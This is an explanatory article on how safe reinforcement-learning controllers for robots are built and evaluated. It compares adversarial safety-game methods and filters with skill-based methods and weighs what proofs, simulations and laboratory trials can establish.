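# Evidence Needed Before Adversarial and Skill-Based Safe Controllers Are Trusted in Physical Systems

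## What are these controllers, and what does "safe" mean for them?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns a task by trial and error while some measure of its unsafe behaviour stays within a limit. The controllers run physical machines such as walking robots, drones, robot arms and cars. Most of the learning happens in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and engineers then load the trained controller onto the real machine.

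Researchers try to make such controllers dependable with two families of methods. Adversarial methods train the controller against a simulated opponent that tries to make it fail. Skill-based methods restrict it to short behaviours learned from earlier data. Researchers usually support both with a theorem or simulation results and run few trials on real machines. How far to trust these controllers depends on what this evidence can show and on what "safe" means, because researchers use the word for at least three different properties.

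### A robot crossing a room

A four-legged robot might have to cross a room without falling. Its computer reads the sensors (joint angles, tilt and turning rate) fifty times a second and each time sends every joint motor a target position. The rule that turns readings into targets is called the policy, and it is usually a neural network. *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for a two-legged robot. Its network takes in the last ten readings, each a list of 72 numbers, and outputs targets for 21 joints every 0.02 seconds. A policy for a four-legged robot differs mainly in these counts.

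An untrained network produces useless twitching. Training improves it using a reward, a score that the designer assigns to each step. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the robot earns points for matching the commanded speed and loses a few for wasted energy or jerky motion. It loses more for driving a joint past its limit, and by far the most when the run ends early, as it would after a fall. The learning algorithm tries variations and shifts the policy towards those that earned a higher total. Training runs in a simulator, a program that uses the body's present state and the motor commands to compute where the body will be a few milliseconds later. Chen and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once.

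Engineers often freeze the policy after training. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that beat champion human players of the racing simulator Gran Turismo. They attribute its success partly to an accurate simulator and partly to a task that hardly changed between races. A robot in a real room may have neither advantage.

A large penalty for falling discourages falls, but a policy that crosses the room faster and occasionally falls can still outscore a careful one, and nobody can tell from the size of the penalty how often the robot will fall. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while training a humanoid to squat. An ordinary reward with a safety penalty did about as well as their constrained method when the penalty had the right weight,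 but that weight varied so much by task that they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

Safe reinforcement learning therefore takes safety out of the reward and gives it a separate number, the cost. For the robot in the room the cost of a step could be 1 if the trunk tilts beyond a set angle or drops below a set height, and 0 otherwise. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. For a run of T steps with rewards r and costs c, it poses this problem:

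maximise E(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) subject to E(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) ≤ d

E stands for the average over many runs, which vary in starting position, sensor noise and the policy's random choices. The number d is the budget. Many versions also give later steps less weight, or use several costs, each with its own budget.

A common way to solve the problem is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward. Training automatically raises λ, the penalty on unsafe steps, when the average cost runs over budget and lowers it when there is slack. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the CMDP is popular partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing algorithms need little change. With neural networks, though, the procedure does not guarantee that even the average cost ends up under budget.

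### Three meanings of "safe"

A policy that solves the CMDP has *expected-cost safety*, which means its total cost, averaged over runs, stays within d. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places this at the lowest of three safety levels, where the method encourages safe behaviour but doesn't guarantee it in any particular run.

*Probabilistic safety* limits the chance that a run contains any violation, for example to 1%. The limit needs a time span. Some work sets it for the whole run and some for each step, and the same limit allows much more risk over a long run when it applies to each step. If each step is safe with probability 99.9%, and the steps are independent, a run of 500 steps is free of violations only about 61% of the time.

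*Robust safety* drops the averaging altogether. It requires that no violation occur under any disturbance within a stated bound. To write it down, a designer has to specify the failure set F, meaning the states the machine must never enter, such as a fall or a collision. The designer also specifies the permitted starting states X₀ and the disturbance bound D, which covers the largest push, friction change or modelling error that the guarantee allows for. The condition, in the form that Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, use for four-legged robots, is then:

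xₖ ∉ F for every start x₀ in X₀, every step k ≥ 0, and every sequence of disturbances w₀, …, wₖ in D

These choices belong to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is required to work safely. Nguyen and colleagues liken the ODD to a social contract between the operator and the public. If the bound covers pushes of up to 50 newtons, a failure under a 60-newton push does not violate the guarantee. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) respond to critics who think formal guarantees aim at absolute safety by explaining that a guarantee rules out only a specified class of failures under specified conditions.

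A numerical example shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose a run lasts 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 decisions a second. Policy A tilts the robot too far for 5 steps in every run. Policy B has no unsafe steps in 99 runs out of 100, but in the other run the robot is on the floor for all 500 steps. Both policies have an expected cost of 5 (for B, 0.01 × 500), so both satisfy a CMDP with a budget of 5. If the chance of any violation in a run is limited to 2%, A fails because it has violations in every run, and B passes because it has them in only 1% of runs. Neither policy is robustly safe, assuming that whatever makes the robot fall under B is within the disturbance bound.

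Ordinary pushes never topple policy C, but one precisely timed series of shoves does, even though each shove is within the bound. Policy C is therefore not robustly safe, although its expected cost and violation probability are both practically zero.

The expected cost is 5 however an unsafe step is defined, but whether A or B is preferable depends on the definition. If an unsafe step means leaning a few degrees too far, A's robot only wobbles, while B's breaks. If it means contact with a person, A's five unsafe steps in every run are intolerable.

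Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of a violation, because that probability can never exceed the expected number. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to link the formulations. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per run, for example, keeps the chance of a violation at or below 1%. But such a budget can be much stricter than the probability limit requires. Policy B meets the 1% limit exactly, yet its expected cost is 500 times the budget. Mestres and colleagues nonetheless train with a cumulative cost of this kind. When they put the violation probability directly into training, learning tended to stall, possibly because one yes-or-no result per run provides too little information to learn from.

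Standard algorithms can produce policies like B. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) re-tested policies from five of them on a simulated navigation task with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step run. Only one algorithm kept its average cost under the budget, at 19, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. It also barely did the task, with a total reward of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best of the others.

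No single meaning of "safe" suits every machine. Hsu and colleagues consider a limit on the probability of failure reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be tolerable. They are much warier of using one for cars, because a car can fail every time in a situation too rare to show up in the statistics.

### Filters, opponents and skills

Once a robot has begun to topple, there may be no command that can stop it from falling. Staying safe therefore means staying in states from which the robot can still recover. A safety filter tries to ensure this while the machine runs. It sits between the policy and the motors and checks each proposed action. If the robot could still recover after the action, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter overrides it, often by switching to a fallback policy designed only to avoid failure, for instance by bringing the robot to a stable stance.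 This allows any task policy to be used, but it is difficult to determine which states are recoverable. According to Hsu and colleagues, exact methods become unworkable beyond about six state variables, and the four-legged robots of Nguyen and colleagues need 36. Neural networks can estimate which states are recoverable for systems with more variables, but the resulting filters carry no guarantee.

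Adversarial training approaches the same difficulty from the side of the disturbances. Nobody can simulate every possible sequence of pushes, so a second neural network learns to choose the ones that make the robot fail, while the robot's policy learns to survive them. The logic comes from game theory: a policy that beats the worst possible opponent beats all the others too. Whether training has actually found the worst possible opponent is a separate matter, and a good deal hangs on it. (The word "adversarial" has another use in robotics. Chen and colleagues train with an "adversarial motion prior", a network that scores how closely the robot's movement resembles recorded examples, and it is no test of safety.)

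In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2025) train one network to compress short sequences of recorded actions into small vectors, called skills, and another to turn those vectors back into actions. For the robot in the room, a skill might be half a second of steady trotting. The policy selects whole skills rather than single motor commands. A further network uses earlier data, including some violations, to estimate how likely each skill is to be unsafe in the current situation, and a planning step steers the choice towards low-risk skills. Zhang and Guo tested the method only in simulated environments.

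### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof can cover infinitely many situations, which testing cannot, but it is about a mathematical model and holds only where its assumptions hold. Mestres and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps violations near the limit during training, then deploy policies trained with it on a humanoid and a small drone. They state that the experiments did not meet some of the theorem's conditions, including the required number of simulated runs per update. The robots' good behaviour is therefore evidence for the algorithm as they ran it, but the theorem does not cover that version. This gap between theory and practice is older than learned controllers. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, complained that engineers use very little of control theory's large body of work on safety and typically set safety margins by experience or rule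 of thumb.

Thousands of simulated runs under varied conditions give a good estimate of how often a policy fails in that simulator, but they cannot reveal an error in the simulator itself. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) reports an example on the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. A backflip policy succeeded in a simulation that used a simplified model of the body, but the real robot rotated too little and landed on its back because the model left out the extra inertia of extended legs.

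One safeguard that takes little effort is to run the same policy in a second simulator built on different physics code. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a learned model of a robot's dynamics predicted steady walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the reference simulator. The check also separates faults of the policy from quirks of the software. *UniLab* (2026) moved policies between two simulators and ran each combination 100 times. The policies kept a perfect success rate at walking, dancing and a wall flip, and did noticeably worse only at a shuttle run. Passing is evidence only that the policy does not depend on the quirks of one simulator, since both may still share a mistake, such as an idealised motor. The evidence is stronger when the second simulator has itself been compared with the real machine, as *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) did.

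Laboratory trials use the real motors, sensors and delays, so the test no longer depends on a model of them. They usually lack variety, and often quantity. After further training, the backflip policy on the Go1 succeeded in nine of ten consecutive attempts, which proves that the robot can do a backflip but is little evidence of the failure rate over a thousand attempts. Chen and colleagues struck their humanoid with a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 metres and showed it recovering, which is good evidence about blows of that size and direction. *Learning Expressive Humanoid Locomotion from Monocular Runway Videos for Robot Fashion Shows* (2026) tested a catwalk gait under narrow conditions, on a straight five-metre path marked with tape, with about 23 steps per test and loose safety belts attached in case of a fall.

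Field use is the only source of failure rates under real conditions, including the floors, pets and bad batteries that no one thought to simulate. But somebody must decide to deploy the machine before any field evidence exists, and evidence about rare events accumulates slowly. Hsu and colleagues describe the "long tail" of unusual situations as a notoriously old problem in autonomous driving, which has far more operating experience than legged robotics. A field record also applies to a particular policy in a particular setting, so it becomes a weaker guide when the policy is retrained or the robot moves to a different kind of building.

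## How do adversarial methods build a safe controller?

Adversarial methods treat safety as a zero-sum game between the controller and an opponent that chooses the disturbances. Nobody can compute the best possible opponent for a walking robot, so researchers train one instead. How far the resulting safety claim can be trusted depends on how they deal with the trained opponent's flaws.

### The safety game

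The game needs a model of how the machine moves:

x′ = f(x, u, d)

The state x lists everything the model tracks. For a four-legged robot, that means 36 numbers: the position and orientation of the trunk, twelve joint angles, and the speeds of all of these. The command is u, and the disturbance is d, which may take any value within the bound D. The state one time step later is x′. The function f is usually a physics simulator.

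Two functions score each state x. The failure margin g(x) is negative exactly when the machine has failed, and otherwise measures how far it is from failure. Nguyen and colleagues require the corners of their robot's trunk to stay at least 10 cm above the ground and its knees at least 5 cm, and define g as the smallest clearance beyond those limits. The target margin l(x) is zero or more exactly when the machine is in a target set T, where a simple, well-understood controller can keep it safe indefinitely. For their robot, T consists of low, almost motionless stances with all four feet on the ground.

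The target set makes the problem finite. Nobody can simulate a robot forever, but a robot that reaches a stable stance without falling on the way can stay there. The outcome of a run is therefore

J = max over τ of min{ l(x_τ), min over s ≤ τ of g(x_s) }

where τ is any moment up to a time limit H. The inner minimum is the closest the robot came to failure before τ, and the outer maximum picks the best moment to stop the clock. J is zero or more only if the robot reached the target at some moment and had not failed before then. A recovery after a fall counts for nothing.

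The value V(x) is the outcome from state x when both sides play perfectly. It satisfies the Isaacs equation, which takes its name from Rufus Isaacs, who worked out the theory of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

A state is winning for the controller if the machine has not failed and either the machine is already in the target set or some command u leads to another winning state whatever disturbance d the opponent picks. The order of "max over u" and "min over d" lets the opponent see the command before choosing the disturbance. The controller has a winning strategy from any state where V(x) ≥ 0. If the time limit is long enough, these are practically all the states from which any controller could guarantee safety.

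### A car braking towards a wall

A car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. Now let a disturbance of up to D m/s² work against the brakes. A downhill gradient of 10% produces a disturbance of about 1 m/s². The controller's best play is to brake fully and the opponent's is to push fully, so if p is the distance to the wall and v the speed, the smallest gap that the car can guarantee is

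V = p − v² / (2(5 − D))

With D = 1 the car needs 12.5 m to stop, and with D = 2 it needs 16.7 m.

A safety filter built for D = 1 lets the car approach at 10 m/s until the wall is 12.5 m away and then brakes. If the true disturbance is 2, the car hits the wall at 5 m/s. The filter's calculation was correct, but its disturbance bound was too small. A filter built for D = 2 would have prevented the crash, but on a flat road it would stop the car 6.7 m short of the wall. This gap grows faster than the bound does. With D = 4 the car needs 50 m to stop, and with D = 5 it can't stop at all, so the filter would have to block driving towards the wall at any speed.

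### Why exact solutions stop at five or six variables

The braking game is simple enough to solve with a formula. For most machines, a computer has to divide the range of each state variable into small intervals, forming a grid of cells, and apply the Isaacs equation to all the cells repeatedly until the values settle. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, solved a game this way for a small simulated car with five state variables: two for position, and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. The grid took up 0.7 gigabytes and had about 91 million cells, which works out at roughly 39 intervals per variable. At that resolution, adding a sixth variable would increase the grid to 27 gigabytes, and adding a seventh would increase it to more than a terabyte. A grid for the 36 variables of a four-legged robot would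 need about 10⁵⁷ cells.

### Training both players

ISAACS, the method that gives the paper its title, replaces the grid with three neural networks. One is the controller and one is the opponent. The third, the critic, estimates Q(x, u, d), the value of the game after the controller has chosen u and the opponent d in state x. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a starting state and an opponent from a leaderboard of opponents saved earlier in training, favouring those that win often, and simulate a run.
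2. Store each step of the run: the state, both players' choices, the next state and its failure margin.
3. Adjust the critic so that its estimates come closer to satisfying the Isaacs equation. For each stored step the critic's target is (1 − γ)g(x′) + γ min{ g(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′) }, where u′ and d′ are the players' next choices and γ is a number slightly below 1. Then shift the opponent towards disturbances that lower the critic's estimate and, less often, shift the controller towards commands that raise it.
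4. From time to time, enter the current controller and opponent in a tournament against the saved ones and drop the worst performers.

This version has no target set; Nguyen and colleagues added one later. The opponent learns more often than the controller because it is supposed to respond to the controller's choice, as it does in the Isaacs equation. The leaderboard keeps the controller from learning to beat only its latest opponent.

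Training against random disturbances takes less computation, but it can miss the worst disturbance, which is usually a particular combination of force, direction and point of contact. Nguyen and colleagues note that the chance of finding that combination at random shrinks exponentially as the disturbance gains dimensions. In Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac's car simulation, controllers trained on random disturbances failed much more often as the disturbance bound grew, while the controller trained against the strongest opponent came close to the exact solution.

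For the five-variable car, the grid solution shows exactly where the networks are wrong. The critic rated unsafe states as safe at a rate of 1.4% and safe states as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%, so most of its errors were on the cautious side. Against the exact worst-case opponent, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states that the exact controller could have survived. Simulated runs against the learned opponent wrongly passed as safe 12% of the states in which the learned controller loses to the exact opponent. Networks for a walking robot can't be checked this way because there is no exact solution to compare them with.

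### Checking actions while the machine runs

Hsu and colleagues then compared three ways of turning the trained networks into a safety filter. They started the car from 395 states in which the task controller would crash it but the learned safety controller could still prevent a crash, and let the exact opponent attack it.

A filter that relied only on the sign of the critic's estimate kept the car safe in 94% of runs. A second filter, which simulated the next few seconds against the learned opponent before allowing each action, raised this to 99%. The third filter, called a robust rollout, reached 100% with a 50-step (five-second) horizon and is the only one of the three backed by a proof. The first filter also reached 100% after the researchers slightly raised its threshold for "safe", but they had to tune that threshold by hand, which is hard to do before a machine is in use.

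The robust rollout uses the learned controller only to suggest an escape route. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by this route, without any disturbance, and adds a feedback rule that steers the car back if it drifts. It then computes a tube around the route containing every state that disturbances within D could produce. If the whole tube avoids the failure set and the car can make the steering corrections, the filter allows the action. Hsu and colleagues prove that the car will then stay safe for at least H + 1 steps under any disturbance in D, where H is the number of steps the filter looks ahead. If a later check fails, the car follows the escape route that already passed. The guarantee has no time limit if the tube also ends inside a suitable target set.

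The proof holds even if the neural networks are badly trained. A badly trained controller produces poor escape routes, so the filter intervenes more often, but the tube still covers every disturbance. The proof does require a correct model, a correct bound D, and a bound on the error from approximating the car's motion by linear equations. In the experiments, the researchers allowed for that error by enlarging D by 5%, which the theorem does not itself justify.

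Tubes also make the filter conservative. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this filter overrode the task controller about five times as often as the exact solution would have. For their four-legged robots, they dropped the tube and went back to simulating a single match against the learned opponent, a method they call a gameplay filter. The simulated robot carries out the task policy's next command and then switches to the fallback policy, while the opponent pushes the robot's trunk with up to 50 newtons. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within three seconds without falling, the filter lets the task policy continue. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over on the real robot. The check ran about 3.5 times a second on one core of an ordinary processor.

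If the simulated robot falls, the filter has found a specific sequence of permitted pushes that defeats the fallback policy, so the intervention was not a false alarm, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. If the robot survives, a better opponent might still have beaten it, so the filter may fail to intervene when it should. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against putting the method in sole charge of a system where a catastrophic failure would be unacceptable. In their simulations, an opponent they trained specifically against the finished filter reduced its rate of safe runs to 3%, compared with 84% or more under random pushes.

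The choice of target set also affects how well a filter works with a short lookahead. In simulation, a filter that required the robot to reach a stable stance had no failures even when it looked only ten steps ahead. A filter that only required the robot not to fall within the lookahead did worse as the lookahead got shorter, because it didn't account for falls just after the lookahead ended. If the lookahead is too short for the robot to reach the target, the gameplay filter intervenes unnecessarily, which is safer than failing to prevent a fall.

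### Getting the training to settle

Two networks that train against each other may never converge, because each time the controller fixes a weakness the opponent has found, it can open another. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) modifies the training to allow a proof about where it converges.

The method changes training in two ways. First, the opponent's learning rate is a fixed multiple of the controller's, so the opponent stays close to its best reply while the controller changes slowly. Second, the critic's update accounts for how both players will react to it. A game with this leader-and-follower structure is called a Stackelberg game. The critic's update needs second derivatives over all the network parameters, so a training step takes about 10.5 times as much computation in the variant used for robots. An approximation reduces this to about 1.8 times.

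At a local minimax equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain from a small change to its parameters, and the controller cannot gain from a small change to its own once the opponent has adjusted. Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to such a point with probability one if the three networks start close enough to it and the opponent learns sufficiently faster than the controller. They assume that the functions involved are smooth, that the learning rates shrink on a suitable schedule, with the critic's shrinking fastest, and that random errors in the updates average out to zero. The approximation that takes less computation may not meet the last condition.

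This theorem is a real result about training, but it offers only limited assurance of safety. Networks start from random parameters, and nothing ensures that those are near an equilibrium. An opponent with very different parameters might still win easily. The theorem also sets no minimum for the controller's performance, so an equilibrium at which the robot always falls would satisfy it. The practical case for the method rests on its experimental results. On a simulated running robot, it earned about 2.7 times the reward of ordinary adversarial training, and in a tugging test on a real four-legged robot, its controller outlasted one trained with ISAACS.

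### Barrier functions learned from the game

The filters described so far mostly do nothing until the last safe moment and then switch to the fallback policy. This can make a robot jerk back and forth between two controllers, and it leaves no room for error in estimating that moment. A control barrier function is a gentler alternative. It measures the remaining safety margin, and the filter limits how much of it the machine may use in one step. If the rule is to keep at least 90% of the margin at each step, a car with 10 m to spare may lose 1 m in the next step, while a car with 1 m to spare may lose only 10 cm. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the task policy proposed, so the car slows gradually.

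The usual difficulty is finding such a function. Engineers typically design it by hand from explicit equations of motion, and to be certain of it they often settle for a safe set much smaller than the true one. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove that the value of the safety game is already a valid barrier function and covers the largest safe set possible. Their version has no target set, only the failure margin. The filter's condition on a command u is

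min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

where β sets how much of the margin must remain, 0.9 × V(x) in the example above. Once Q and V are known, the condition needs no equations of motion, so it works with a simulator whose inner workings are hidden.

The proof applies to the exact value, which can't be computed for a walking robot. The version that runs on the robot uses a critic trained adversarially, as in ISAACS and MAGICS, and a second network that predicts the worst disturbance for any command. Oh and colleagues trained this second network against controllers saved from several training runs, because a filter may consider commands that the final controller would never use. They prove a much weaker result for the learned version. If the predicted disturbance is at least as bad as any that slightly altered versions of the network would choose, a command that meets the condition against it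 also meets the condition against those versions. They say that a neural approximation cannot rely directly on the theory of the exact solution, and suggest verifying the approximation afterwards, for example with gameplay rollouts.

In the first experiment, on a pendulum with two state variables, the learned safe set nearly matched the exact one computed on a grid and was much larger than the safe sets of two hand-designed barriers. All three filters kept the pendulum upright in every test, so the learned filter's advantage was that it allowed more freedom of movement. The second experiment applied pushes of up to 50 newtons to a simulated four-legged robot. The barrier filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38% for a switching filter and 16% for the task policy alone. Its smoother interventions also let the robot keep walking. But the attacker in these trials was the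 same network that the barrier filter uses to predict disturbances, so the 100% success rate may not carry over to other attackers.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result from a later experiment in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They trained a filter with MAGICS and used it as a learned barrier function for simulated four-legged robots. The robots played a game in which each tries to cross the other's line, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The paper's theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. With such a filter, a robot that starts in a safe state would never break these rules. With the learned filter, the robots got through 90% of games without a violation in the symmetric version and 88% in a version with one attacker and one defender.

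### Does planning for the worst case make robots timid?

Many engineers expect a robot that must survive the worst push at every moment to move as if that push were coming, even though it usually isn't. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe this as the common view of safety filters. They also cite earlier reports of jerky, oscillating behaviour when a task policy that didn't account for the filter kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept overriding them.

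Nguyen and colleagues reply that "worst case" refers only to the conditions the designer chose to include. If a robot guards against pushes that nobody cares about, the designer should remove those pushes from the operational design domain. If people do care about them, the robot isn't being too cautious. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with lifts, which engineers certify for all loads up to a stated weight, not for 95% of them. With a gameplay filter, a designer can also examine individual cases, since the filter records the simulated fall that triggered each intervention.

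Oh and colleagues prove that training inside a perfect safety filter can reach the same long-run reward as the best safe policy. Such a filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so it does not alter the best safe policy. The proof is short and convincing, but it applies only if the designer has a perfect filter. A learned filter that wrongly rejects safe states, as the ISAACS critic did at a rate of 20%, can rule out the best safe policy. The proof also compares the robot only with other safe policies, so the robot still forgoes any extra reward a riskier policy would have earned.

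Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, which suggests that it matters a lot when the filter is added. Policies trained with the filter in place won 76.5% of their symmetric games, more than any of the eight alternatives: four conventional safe reinforcement learning policies, and the same four with the filter added after training. In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made the conventional policies safer, by up to 22 percentage points, with little effect on how often they won. In the attacker-and-defender game, it reduced the best conventional policy's win rate from 68% to 46%. Because the conventional policies had trained without the filter, they kept attempting moves that it blocked.

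So the objection holds for filters that engineers add to a finished controller, and for cautious approximations such as tubes. It is weaker against worst-case planning itself, where the caution comes mainly from the size of the disturbance bound. But following the advice to shrink the bound can make the controller unsafe. A car whose filter allows for a disturbance of 1 m/s² instead of 2 can drive 4.2 m closer to the wall before braking, but it will hit the wall if the hill is steep enough.

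## How do skill-based methods try to keep learning safe?

Skill-based methods recombine movements from recordings of earlier behaviour. The policy therefore starts with movements that have already worked, instead of random motor commands that would often make the robot fall. This matters most when the policy has to be learned on the physical robot. The protection this gives depends on what the recordings contain and how well the method can tell risky skills from safe ones.

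### Learning skills from recordings

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) introduced SPiRL, the skill model that Zhang and Guo later adopted. It needs recordings of states and actions, but no rewards or task labels. A skill is a sequence of H consecutive actions. An encoder network compresses the sequence into a small vector z, and a decoder network turns z back into actions. For a twelve-joint robot, ten actions are 120 numbers, and z might have ten. A third network, the prior, takes the state s at the start of the sequence and predicts which z the encoder will produce. All three networks learn from randomly chosen H-step excerpts of the recordings.

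Training minimises

Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² + β KL(q(z|a), N(0, I)) + KL(q(z|a), p(z|s))

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term makes the decoded actions â match the recorded actions a. The second keeps the encoder's output q close to a standard bell curve, so that nearby vectors stand for similar movements. The third adjusts only the prior p, which learns what the recorded robot tended to do in each state.

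When the robot learns a new task, its policy chooses a z, the decoder produces H actions, and the robot carries out all of them before the policy chooses again. The training objective is the task reward minus α times the KL distance between the policy and the prior, so choosing skills that are unlikely given the recordings lowers the objective.

The prior matters as much as the skills. In a simulated maze, Pertsch and colleagues found that choosing skills at random often led to collisions, while skills drawn from the prior took the robot down corridors and through doorways. None of the methods they compared with theirs reached the goal during training. They suggest using priors learned from human demonstrations in applications such as autonomous driving, where random exploration is dangerous.

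That is a good reason to expect fewer accidents, but the prior learns what was common in the data, which may not be what was safe. In another maze experiment, the recorded robot hit walls an average of 2.5 times per run. A policy trained with the resulting prior still learned to reach the goal every time. The reward depended only on reaching the goal, so it did not discourage the policy from hitting walls too.

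### Learning from unsafe examples

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) argue in *SAFER* that removing unsafe recordings can backfire, because a model that was never trained on an unsafe action may still rate it as likely. They found this problem in PARROT, an earlier skill method.

SAFER trains on safe and unsafe actions together, raising the likelihood of the safe ones and lowering that of the unsafe ones. A second network summarises the last 16 camera images in a "safety variable", which might record where the obstacles are. SAFER decodes each latent action z into a single robot action, so unlike SPiRL it responds to the robot's state at every step.

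The paper also proves, under two assumptions, that every action will be safe if the policy may only choose z within some distance η of zero. The first assumption is that a safe action exists in every state, so the proof does not cover a robot that has already begun to topple. The second is that training has made every safe action much more likely than every unsafe one, which is most of what a user would want proved. In the experiments, Slack and colleagues chose η so that up to 15% of the actions within the limit could be unsafe.

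Slack and colleagues tested SAFER on six simulated tasks in which a robot arm lifts an object out of a box without touching the sides. Over 50,000 training steps, it had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on all six, but the number of violations ranged from 7 to 1,707 depending on the task. The method also needs recordings in which someone has labelled the unsafe actions, and they acknowledge that such data may be hard to get.

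### Predicting which skills are risky

Zhang and Guo's Safe Skill Planning (SSkP) adds a risk predictor to the SPiRL model. The predictor is a small network that estimates P(s, z), the probability that starting skill z in state s leads to a violation. Each skill is a sequence of ten actions, represented by a vector of ten numbers.

The training data is hard to label. If a recorded robot falls within ten steps of a state, that state and its skill form an unsafe example. But the skill may have been a bad choice even if the robot doesn't fall within ten steps. For example, a robot that loses its balance on step eight and hits the ground on step twelve would count as safe. Demonstrations also contain few failures, so a predictor trained on ordinary "safe" and "unsafe" labels would have very few unsafe examples to learn from.

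Zhang and Guo therefore use positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the remaining examples as a mixture of safe and unsafe. Let m be the estimated share of unsafe examples. The predictor minimises

m L₁(unsafe) + max{0, L₀(unlabelled) − m L₀(unsafe)}

L₁ is the average of −log P, which is large when the predictor gives known unsafe examples a low risk. L₀ is the average of −log(1 − P), which is large when the predictor gives examples a high risk. The unlabelled group contains some unsafe examples, so the subtraction removes their estimated contribution to avoid penalising the predictor for rating them as risky. The maximum stops the estimated loss on safe examples from falling below zero, which would be a sign of overfitting.

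Suppose 10% of the unlabelled examples are actually unsafe, and the predictor correctly gives those examples a risk of 0.9 and the rest a risk of 0.1. L₀ for the whole group is about 0.33, of which 0.23 comes from the hidden unsafe examples. Ordinary training would push the predictor to give those examples a lower risk. After the subtraction, only the 0.10 from the safe examples remains.

The correction works if the known unsafe examples are typical of the hidden ones. Here they are not, because the known examples led to a fall within ten steps and the hidden ones would take longer. The predictor may therefore still miss slow failures.

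The labels have a second weakness. Near the end of a recording there are too few actions left to encode a skill, so Zhang and Guo take the skill for every recorded state from the prior. The label therefore records what happened after the demonstrator's actions, but the predictor learns to associate it with a skill that the prior proposed. That skill may be similar to what the demonstrator did, but the predictor could end up better at identifying dangerous states than dangerous skills. Later training adds examples from the robot's own experience, but only about one in ten of these uses the skill that the robot carried out.

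### Searching for a low-risk skill

Before each skill, SSkP searches for one with a low predicted risk:

1. Sample skills from the current policy and fit a bell curve to them, with a mean and a spread for each of the ten numbers in z.
2. Draw 512 skills from this curve and have the predictor score each one.
3. Keep the 64 with the lowest predicted risk and fit a new curve to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been six rounds, then draw one skill from the last curve and carry it out.

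The paper's pseudocode starts the search from the prior instead of the policy. If the robot violates the safety condition, the run ends. The new experience then updates both the policy and the predictor.

The search uses only risk. Reward influences the result through the starting curve, because the policy has learned to prefer skills that earn more reward. The method also has no risk threshold above which the robot does not act. If all 512 skills have a predicted risk of 80% or more, the robot still carries out one drawn from the final curve, whereas a safety filter would switch to a fallback policy.

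Searching hard for low predicted risk also tends to find skills whose risk the predictor underestimates. Zhang and Guo tested the search on 100 states for each robot and found that the average predicted risk fell from round to round. Because the same predictor did the scoring, this shows that the search lowers predicted risk, but evidence that the chosen skills are actually safer has to come from the training results.

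### Results in simulation

Zhang and Guo trained four simulated robots (Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid) in a version of the MuJoCo physics simulator. A violation meant toppling over for Ant and Hopper, and the head hitting the ground for Cheetah and Humanoid. The researchers trained each method for one million steps, with three training runs per robot, and counted every violation during training.

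The experiments compared SSkP with three other methods. Recovery RL switches to a learned recovery policy when a state looks risky. CPQ lowers the estimated value of unsafe behaviour, and SMBPO learns a model of the robot's motion and penalises predicted failures. The table gives the average reward per step divided by the total number of violations, multiplied by 1,000. Higher scores are better.

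| Robot | SSkP | SMBPO | Recovery RL | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 | **28.68** | 13.12 | 11.80 |
| Cheetah | **173.72** | 147.00 | 146.30 | 92.25 |
| Hopper | **8.86** | 5.74 | 7.10 | 6.21 |
| Humanoid | **0.72** | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

SSkP leads by 18% on Cheetah and 25% on Hopper. Its lead on Humanoid is about 1%, which means little because there were three runs and no reported spread for the ratio. On Ant, SMBPO beats SSkP by 22%.

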